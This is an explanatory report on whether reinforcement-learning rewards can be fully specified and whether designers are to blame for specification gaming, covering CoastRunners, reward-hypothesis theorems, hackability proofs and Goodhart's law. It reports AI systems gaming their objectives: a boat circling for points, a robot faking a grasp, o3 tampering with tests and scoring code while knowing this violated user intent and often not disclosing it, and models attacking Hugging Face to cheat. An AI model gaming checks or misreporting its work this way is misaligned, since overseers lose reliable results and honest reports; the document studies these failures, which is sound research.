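# Can an AI's reward ever be completely specified, and are designers to blame when it is not?

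## What would a complete reward specification be, and why does blame depend on it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and training makes the actions that earned high scores more likely. Designers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and, in recent years, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. A recurring problem is that a program can earn an excellent score without doing what its designers wanted. Whether the designers are to blame depends partly on whether they could have written a scoring rule that gave high scores only for what they wanted.

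The standard example is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI's researchers had trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was 20 percent higher than human players', and higher than a boat could earn by completing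 the course normally.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clean run of the course hits 100 targets and then ends, while each turn of the lagoon hits three. After 34 turns the circling boat is ahead, and each further turn adds to its lead.

Later retellings are unclear about where the points came from, which matters for blame. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning towards the goal. In OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's ordinary score and nobody added anything. Using that score was the standard convention for such experiments, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. So the designer here picked a score but did not draw the track or place the targets.

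### Rewards, proxies and gaming

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or outcome, such as points for each target. A policy specifies which action a system takes, or the probability of each action, in every situation it might meet. Training searches for a policy that earns a high total reward, and circling in the lagoon is such a policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy optimises the implemented reward, whatever the designer had in mind.

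The true reward is the scoring that would match what the designer wants in every case. Usually nobody has written it down. The scoring that training uses instead is called a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. People can also create a proxy when they teach an agent by judging its behavior. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, human evaluators judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

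*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a gap for each action in each situation, equal to the proxy reward minus the true reward. In the lagoon, that gap is large. The designer cannot compute the gap and fix it, because the computation needs the true reward, which nobody has.

Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. Many sources call it reward hacking, but they use that name for rather different events. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, separates exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the software that runs the task, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and it warns against combining them into one rate. A LessWrong post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, points out that, on the common definition, the term describes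 a relation between a model, the reward it trained on, and a true reward that the speaker assumes. Without the assumption that a boat should finish its race, circling a lagoon for points is just a very good strategy. Krakovna and colleagues similarly acknowledge that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from undesirable to brilliant, and that they know of no objective way to tell the two apart.

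The pattern has continued beyond its early, comic examples. Rogero traces it from the boat through deliberate cheating on coding tests to July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

### Three meanings of "complete"

Someone who asks whether OpenAI could have given the boat a complete reward may be asking any of three questions. Does a correct reward function exist, meaning some assignment of numbers, however long, that ranks the boat's possible behaviours as the designers would? Could a person produce it, either by writing it out or by teaching it through examples and judgements? Does optimising the reward give acceptable behaviour in every case the system can reach? DeepMind researchers have drawn a roughly parallel distinction, which Analytics India Magazine summarised as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

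A complete specification might exist even if no designer could write it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the authors doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They also describe designers who can recognise the right answer but cannot practically give it often enough. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask people whether they had lost anything, but not every time it picked something up.

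Writing the goal down doesn't guarantee that anyone can train an agent on it, either. In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a test, the ultimate goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A computer can easily detect when an agent has done this, but agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success gives them nothing to learn from, as Dharna and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore commonly reward the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels, killing monsters.

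An AI can sometimes behave acceptably even when its reward is incorrect. Dharna and colleagues argue that the boat probably would not have learned to circle for ever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. The score would still have been just as poor a description of winning a race, but the researchers might never have found out.

In this report, a reward specification is complete if no policy the system could come to follow earns a high proxy reward while behaving in a way the designer would reject. Completeness depends on the reward, the environment and the system together, so the same reward function can be complete in one environment and incomplete in another. It can also become incomplete without anyone editing it, if the learning algorithm improves. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification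 through an intricate solution that a poorer algorithm would never find.

The definition leaves out some failures. Amodei and colleagues describe cases in which the formal objective is correct but the system still does harm, because it is exploring or because it learned the wrong lesson from its training data. Their cleaning robot, for example, might try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. That would be a mistake by the standard of the robot's own reward, not a high-scoring loophole, so a more complete reward would not fix it.

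How much designers can fairly be blamed depends on what was missing. If no correct reward function exists for a task, they can't be blamed for failing to find it. If one exists but no person could write or teach it, they have an excuse for not supplying it, though perhaps not for going ahead without it. If the reward they used fails only on tracks with a lagoon where targets keep reappearing, they made the more ordinary mistake of not checking the track.

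### Two readings of the same failure

On one reading, the people who trained the boat made the mistake, because they chose the wrong score and the agent did what that score rewarded. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, make the causal part of this claim when they attribute such behaviours to "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm".

There are good reasons to accept this reading. Krakovna and colleagues point to Move 37, which startled expert Go players when DeepMind's AlphaGo program played it against Lee Sedol. They attribute the move to the same ingenuity that lets an algorithm exploit a faulty score, and nobody has a way to remove the exploitation while keeping the inventiveness. The boat also broke no instruction, since none required it to finish. Dharna and colleagues say the NetHack agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable",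 and they trace the failure to the use of game score as a substitute for progress. The reading is also practical, because a designer who accepts it knows where to start repairs.

How much is attributed to the designer depends on how broadly one defines "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment and the designer's unspoken assumptions as well as the reward. Under this definition, a simulated robot that exploited a software bug to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together also had a badly specified task. They don't accuse anyone, though, and write that the false assumptions are more likely to be details that never occurred to the designer. Amodei and colleagues considered treating each overlooked side effect as the individual designer's responsibility, but thought it worth looking for general remedies instead, because much the same side effects occur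 across very different tasks. The term "designer error" tends to conflate the claim that a faulty objective caused a failure with the separate claim that its author deserves blame.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) states the opposite view most clearly. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had found models tampering with tests and scoring code on programming and research tasks. It attributed this to models that "seem misaligned with the user's goals", and ruled out ignorance of what users want. After o3, an OpenAI model, had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then tried adding instructions to the prompt of one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reproduces the results: o3 proposed a hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 95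 percent when asked for methods the task's designer likely intended, 80 percent when told not to cheat and 70 percent when told not to reward hack. With so few runs the differences are small (95 percent is three runs more than 80), but there is little sign that spelling out the intention solved the problem. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by an author at the safety group Redwood Research, reports similar cheating on very difficult tasks, often undisclosed.

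METR does not make the same charge against the CoastRunners agent, which it says had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented and could not have known that it was gaming anything. Even for o3 the evidence is uneven. On some tasks, o3's answers reliably described its actions as matching the user's intentions, and METR allows that a model might treat an evaluation as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair. o3 also received no reward from METR's tests, which complicates the claim that it simply did what it was scored on. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded, so a defender of the designer-error reading can place the fault earlier, in whatever gaps the training scores contained.

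The disagreement also appears in how the boat race has been classified. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* lists it as a case of OpenAI allegedly harming itself, and includes labels from several classification schemes. One scheme gives the nature of the problem as "Specification". Another, which a machine applied, puts it under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, and lists the AI as the main cause.

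### The argument in four steps

METR's case rests on what a particular model appears to know. A more general objection to the designer-error reading would apply to the boat as well. It goes like this:

1. No finite objective covers everything its designer wants.
2. A strong optimiser exploits what the objective leaves out.
3. So no designer could have prevented gaming.
4. So "designer error" explains nothing, and gaming is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues or does and what the relevant people want.

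Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a strong version of the opening steps, adapted from the economics of incentive contracts. They assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that any evaluation misses some of them, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that effort is limited. They derive that the agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, and call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) separately support these steps in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, where they proved that on large enough sets of policies essentially every useful proxy that differs from the true reward is hackable. However, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) stresses that some safe proxy always exists when the set of policies is finite.

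Each step of the argument can fail independently. For a small enough task, an objective might cover everything that matters, and then the argument would not apply. Even if every objective leaves something out, the system might be unable to affect what is missing, or might gain nothing by neglecting it, so that even a strong optimiser has nothing to exploit. Even if some gaming is certain, a designer might still have been able to prevent this particular case. OpenAI suggests in its own post that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. A cause that nobody could have removed may still be the cause, so getting from "nobody could have prevented it" to "the diagnosis explains nothing" requires a further premise about what explanations are for. The conclusion also combines a claim about explanation with a claim about classification, and someone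 could agree that the boat was misaligned while still attributing its circling to the score.

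## Is there a correct reward function, and is anything short of it safe to optimise?

The first step of the argument would be easy to prove for any goal that had no correct reward function. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that every goal has one. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

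### Which goals a reward function can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Because outcomes are often uncertain, the preferences must also cover lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of one history and a 30 percent chance of another. The environment only limits which histories the agent can bring about, and is not part of the goal.

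Four of their conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
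- Continuity: if the apple is best, the banana second and the chocolate worst, some lottery between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions can score every history so that, of any two lotteries, the one they prefer has the higher average score. The agent's reward at each step can then be the amount by which that step raised the score of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require a record of everything that has happened, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Practitioners normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it.

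A fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. If the same step t is added to the start of two histories, A and B, the strength of preference between the lengthened histories must equal the strength of preference between A and B times a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. So an early step can make the rest of the history matter less, but it can't reverse which continuation is better.

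Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward represents them. The value of a history that begins with step t is then

r(t) + γ(t) × (value of the rest of the history),

where r is the reward function, and r is unique apart from its scale. The "only if" matters as much as the "if", because a goal that breaks any of the conditions has no such reward. The result extends to a designer who wants something from a separate agent. The histories then consist of what the designer observes, which may include things the agent can't perceive.

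### Goals that break the conditions

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a very small task that no Markov reward can express. The agent has the same two actions available in two situations, and the designer wants it to take a different action in each.

A robot passes through two rooms, each with a window, and its owner wants exactly one window open. The reward may depend only on which room the robot is in and what it does there. Only the difference between opening and not opening matters in each room, so we can set the reward for leaving a window shut to 0 and call the rewards for opening the first and second windows a and b. Opening either window alone must earn more than opening neither, so a and b are both positive. But then opening both earns a + b, which is more than a or b alone, so the robot opens both.

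A more natural case is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies do this (always up, down, left or right), and no Markov reward scores all four above every other policy.

These tasks break the fifth condition. Whether opening the second window is good depends on what the robot did with the first, so an earlier step reverses a preference about a later one. Designers can fix this by including the state of the first window in the robot's current situation. The reward for opening the second window can then be positive when the first is shut and negative when it is open. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolved the original example by enriching the state in this way. So a reward function could express the goal, but not using the original description of the situation.

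Abel and colleagues also tried to measure how common such tasks are. In small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and more failed as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people's goals are not random sets of policies, so we can infer little from these fractions about how often a real designer would run into trouble.

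The test was also strict because it required all acceptable policies to tie for first place. An owner who wants at least one window open can't get that tie, since the rewards a, b and a + b are equal only if all are zero. But setting a and b to 1 ranks all three acceptable policies above leaving both windows shut, which is probably all the owner needs.

Other goals break the older conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while causing no more than one scratch a day on average. Plan A delivers ten parcels with one scratch, and plan B delivers fourteen with two, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose the owner flips a coin each morning and keeps the robot at home on tails. Plan A then averages five parcels and half a scratch, while plan B averages seven parcels and one scratch, which the limit allows, so the owner prefers B. This reversal violates independence,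 because both plans were combined with the same chance of staying at home. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example with this structure to show that goals with such limits don't always reduce to one reward. The owner can still write the goal down as a reward plus a limit, but not as a single reward.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise a deeper objection, to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice can't be, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. An extra pound a week would settle the choice for someone indifferent between two jobs, but someone who can't compare a career in medicine with one in music may still be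 unable to choose after the same pay rise. A reward function can't leave such a pair unranked, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

This is a good objection to the idea that every designer has a single true reward. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of a complete specification, which requires only that no high-scoring policy be one the designer would reject. In the 2021 paper, Abel and colleagues let the designer rank only some of the policies and ask merely that the reward respect those rankings. Several reward functions may do so while disagreeing about the pairs that the designer couldn't compare, and the designer would have no ranking by which to call any of them wrong. (A system that settled thousands of hard cases the same way might still be objectionable, even if no single choice was. But then the designer has a preference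 about the pattern, and that preference belongs in the goal.)

### Whether a designer could find it

For many goals, then, a correct reward function exists, at least if the description of the situation is rich enough, but a designer may still have been unable to find it.

In one sense, a suitable reward is always easy to define. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) credits earlier work by Leike and others with showing that a reward function can make any desired behaviour optimal. If the desired policy takes one definite action in each situation, the reward can be 1 for that action and 0 for any other. In Go, this would mean rewarding only the best move in every position. But a designer who could write that reward would already know how to play perfectly and would not need to train a system.

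The constructive results have the same limitation. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds a Markov reward for a task whenever one exists, and correctly reports when none exists. But the designer has to supply a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. With three actions, there are only 81 policies that take a definite action in each of four situations, but about 3.5 billion for twenty situations. The algorithm is fast relative to the length of the list, but the designer still has to write it. Bowling and colleagues also describe an efficient procedure, but it starts from preferences that already rank every lottery over histories.

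Abel and colleagues conclude that designers also need to know precisely which environment the agent will operate in, because uncertainty about it may make a suitable reward impossible to design. They prove that a task can have a correct reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Even if each track in a racing game like CoastRunners has a score that rewards good racing, there may be no single score that does so on every track.

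Proof that a correct reward function exists therefore removes only one of the designer's possible excuses, that there was none to find. The practical question is whether a function close to the correct one would have been good enough.

### When a proxy puts two policies in the wrong order

The theorem on large sets of policies mentioned earlier depends on a precise definition of a bad proxy. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

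J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that the true reward scores differently.

Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The first, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, gives every policy the same score, so it can't put any two in the wrong order, but it can't guide training either. The second ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it is equivalent to the true reward for this purpose. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know whether any useful proxy lies between these extremes.

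Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is the set of rooms it cleans. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], with one number for each room in that order. The designer might leave out the kitchen and use [1, 1, 0], or leave out the bedroom as well and use [1, 0, 0].

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
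|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives equal scores to many sets of rooms that the owner values differently, but it is unhackable because whenever it scores one set above another, the higher-scoring set has at least as high a true reward.

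Leaving out details about how much each room matters can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a simpler proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that omissions are fine as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing that remains.

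The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only if the robot cannot randomise. If it can, it could clean only the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time. This policy averages 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy above the second, while the true reward ranks it below, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

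### Why randomising leaves no safe near misses

Randomising has this effect on almost any proxy, for a reason that lies in how rewards add up. A policy's visit count for an action in a situation is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less if the designer discounts the future. Each occasion earns the same reward whatever else happens, so the policy's value is each reward multiplied by its visit count, added up over all situations and actions:

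J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R is the reward for action a in situation s, and F is the visit count. That makes value linear in visit counts. Doubling the frequency of an action doubles its contribution, and combinations earn nothing extra. (The window task failed for the same reason.) For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are just the three probabilities of cleaning each room.

We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same true reward as a given policy lie on a flat surface through its point, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Policies with the same proxy reward also lie on a flat surface through that point. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and between them is a wedge where the proxy reward is higher than the given policy's and the true reward is lower. If the robot has any policy in that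 wedge, the proxy is hackable.

Whether such a policy is available depends on how many policies there are. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a sufficiently small change in action probabilities. There are then policies in every direction around that point, including the wedge. With this condition, Skalse and colleagues prove that any two unhackable rewards, neither of them trivial, must rank all the policies identically. The proof has three steps:

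1. Take any two policies that tie on the true reward. They may lie far from the open set, so make small copies of them inside it: start from a policy in the open set and move a tiny fraction of the way towards each of the two. Because value is linear, the copies also tie on the true reward.
2. Look at the two flat surfaces through the first copy. If they differed, some policy in the open set would lie in the wedge between them and make the rewards hackable. So they must be the same surface.
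3. The second copy lies on the true reward's surface, so it lies on the proxy's surface too, and the copies tie on the proxy. By linearity, so do the two original policies.

The same reasoning works with the proxy and true reward swapped, so the two rewards tie on exactly the same pairs. Since they never order a pair in opposite ways, their rankings are identical.

Skalse and colleagues offer a shorter argument for agents that can flip a coin at the start and then stick to the plan it selects. Suppose one plan is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. On each reward, any policy scores the same as some mixture of these two plans, meaning a random choice between them. Suppose a policy matches a mixture with a 30 percent chance of the best plan on the true reward, but a 70 percent chance on the proxy. A 50 percent mixture scores higher than the policy on the true reward and lower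 on the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies the same way.

The theorem still applies if a designer tries to exclude policies that no competent agent would follow by considering only policies within some small margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always take one definite action in each situation, because both sets contain an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same conclusions with a different argument. At each policy, it compares the directions of change that most increase each of the two values. If the directions differ anywhere in the open set, a small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. If they agree throughout, the rankings agree.

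Skalse and colleagues argued, however, that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In a finite environment, the policies that take one definite action in each situation form such a set. If the true reward gradually changes into its opposite, some pair of policies must be the first to swap places in the ranking, and they tie just before they swap. The reward at that point is a proxy that ranks those two policies as equal but doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

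They required only that two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot has three hours and can choose only whether to clean for zero, one, two or three of them, resting otherwise. If an hour of cleaning earns more reward than an hour of rest, more cleaning is always better. If it earns less, more cleaning is always worse, and if it earns the same, all four policies tie. So any proxy is equivalent to the true reward, the reverse of it, or trivial. The correction is minor, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, and most realistic sets of policies meet the extra condition.

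The guarantee for finite sets of policies is also modest: at least one safe proxy exists, but it might differ from the true reward by only a single tie. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two situations and two actions, and therefore four deterministic policies. For each ranking that a reward function could produce, exactly one pair of policies could be made to tie without making the whole reward trivial. The designer needs to know the true ranking to identify that pair.

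### How much a misranked pair matters

A hackable proxy may be perfectly good to optimise. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer slightly undervalues the kitchen and uses [1, 1, 0.99]. If the robot can randomise, this proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic 99.5 percent of the time scores 0.995, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0.99, although the owner would prefer the kitchen. That mistake loses the owner only one two-hundredth of a room, and the highest-scoring policy on this proxy is still to clean all three rooms, which is what the owner wants.

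Some pairs of near-optimal policies are still misranked, as the theorem predicts, but this matters little here. The best possible proxy score is 2.99, and any policy within 0.1 of it has a true reward of at least 2.89 out of 3. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], by contrast, a policy can get the maximum score of 2 while leaving the kitchen untouched.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests a way to take the size of a misranking into account. It studies errors in an agent's model of its environment, and counts a misranking only if it exceeds a chosen tolerance on both measures. One step of its proof also applies to rewards. If the proxy and true totals never differ by more than some amount for any policy, no pair of policies can be misranked by more than that amount on both. Because this condition applies to totals, longer tasks need more accurate rewards at each step. An error of 0.01 per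 step can add up to 1 over a hundred steps.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of policies as misranked even if the agent would never have found the better one. A dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, for example, but they remark that this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They consider every pair because nobody can predict well which policies training will pass through or where it will stop. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever path training took. That guarantee is valuable, but a proxy without it may still cause no problems, since hackability is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking".

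Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a specification can be incomplete without being unsafe. They propose a different test, which is whether any policy that maximises the specified criterion is unacceptable by the standards the designer actually holds. If so, the specification has a defect that could have consequences. If every maximising policy is acceptable, the omissions do no harm as long as the system really maximises the criterion.

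This test and hackability give different answers for the cleaning robot. If the robot can randomise, the proxy [1, 1, 0.99] is hackable, but it passes the test because its only maximising policy is to clean everything. If the robot can make only definite choices, [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, but one of its maximising policies is to clean just the attic and bedroom. It therefore fails if the owner insists on a clean kitchen, though an owner content with any two clean rooms could use it safely. Whether a proxy is good enough thus depends on what the owner would accept as well as on what the proxy leaves out.

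The Sienickis' test has weaknesses too. They stress that it identifies a possible defect but doesn't predict what a deployed system will do, since a tie-break, a permission or some other safeguard might keep the system from the bad policy. The test can also miss real failures, because trained systems often don't maximise anything. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners only had to find a policy that outscored those it had already tried. If the best possible score had required a very good lap of the full course, the game's score would have passed the test, but the agent might still have stayed in the lagoon. Outside toy examples, designers also rarely know which policies maximise the reward.

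Skalse and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from their theorem. They treat a reward for a narrow task as a proxy for everything people value, and infer that the two will always be hackable. They think this suggests that reward functions must either encode broad human values, which may be intractable, or risk being hacked. The inference is sound if "hackable" has its technical meaning, but it does not follow that a narrow reward will lead to bad behaviour, and their own dishwashing example shows why. They themselves caution against strong conclusions, and mention ordinary remedies such as limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

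The theorem alone does not establish the second step of the argument, that a strong optimiser exploits what the objective leaves out. It guarantees that an imperfect proxy misranks some pair of policies, but exploitation also requires that raising the proxy leads the system to a policy the designer would reject. A better optimiser of [1, 1, 0.99] cleans the house more reliably, whereas one given [1, 1, 0] gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen. If the designer adds even a small penalty for using electricity, the second optimiser does best by leaving the kitchen dirty.

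## When does optimising an imperfect reward make results worse?

People who expect a strong optimiser to exploit a flawed reward often cite Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997.

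Under either version, results on the goal itself may keep improving, level off or decline after the measure stops being informative. Whether they count as worse also depends on the comparison. A chatbot trained too long on a flawed score may be worse than it was halfway through training, yet still better than when it started. The second step of the argument requires at least a decline from an earlier peak, which hackability alone doesn't guarantee.

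### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that break the link between a measure and a goal. All four could affect a language model trained on automatic scores. For chatbots, these scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise scores. If a reward model's scores are noisy, the top-scoring answer out of a hundred is probably good but probably also overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but note that high-scoring candidates are still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest of the four types to overcome,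 because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes outcomes beyond the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit. A chatbot that optimises the model's scores may then write far more than readers want.

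Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a measure that was only correlated with the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. Padding an answer then makes it longer without making it more informative, even if many good answers are at least as long.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the payment. A coding model that rewrites its tests instead of fixing the program seems similar. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the ways models manipulate the environment that scores them. But calling it adversarial assumes that the model's goals differ from its designers', which is part of the disagreement between the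 two readings of the boat race. Without that assumption, it fits the causal category, because the model manipulates the measure directly.

### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

To predict when results will get worse, we need assumptions about the errors. In the simplest case, each answer's score is its true value plus an error that is independent of that value. If both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, then, as Gao and colleagues show,

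expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, and a score of 6 predicts 3. The scores overstate quality, but selecting for higher ones still improves the expected result.

This depends on how quickly a bell curve falls away from its centre, which makes two moderate deviations more likely than one large one with the same total. If the true value and the error both have variance 1, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a true value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 4.

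The opposite holds for heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Suppose true values are still normal with variance 1, but errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has variance 3. For large scores, the expected true value is then roughly 4 divided by the score. The table compares these errors with normal errors of the same variance.

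| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, mild selection for high scores helps, but stronger selection brings the expected true value back towards zero, the average for all answers. An answer that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary answer with a very large error.

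If the selector keeps every answer that scores above some threshold, and the errors in the scores are independent of the answers' true quality, the answers it keeps can't be worse on average than the original pool. This is because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of clearing the threshold as a worse one. Independent errors can still leave the selected answers no better than the pool.

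El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that when a measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, it may be counterproductive to keep less than a certain fraction of the candidates. That fraction is roughly the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. By this rule, even if a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 is good enough to select roughly the best candidate in 50 billion.

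Light tails don't guarantee success if errors depend on true values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which true values are normal with variance 1, and only answers with true values between −1 and 1 receive any error. Those errors are normal, with an average of zero and a variance of 4. Almost every very high score then belongs to a middling answer, because a middling answer with a large error is much more common than an outstanding answer with none. However high the threshold, selection can't push the average true value much above 1. (They put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling answers need the least luck.)

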